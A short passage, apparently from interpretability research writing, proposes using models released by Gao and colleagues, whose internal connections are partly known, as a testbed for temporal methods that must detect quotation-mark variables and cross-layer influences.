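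The models that Gao and colleagues released could be used to test temporal methods, because some of the models' internal connections are already known. Researchers could train a method on the models' activations and check whether it finds separate variables for the presence and type of a quotation mark. Since the known connections run from one layer to another, the method would have to model influences between layers as well as between tokens.
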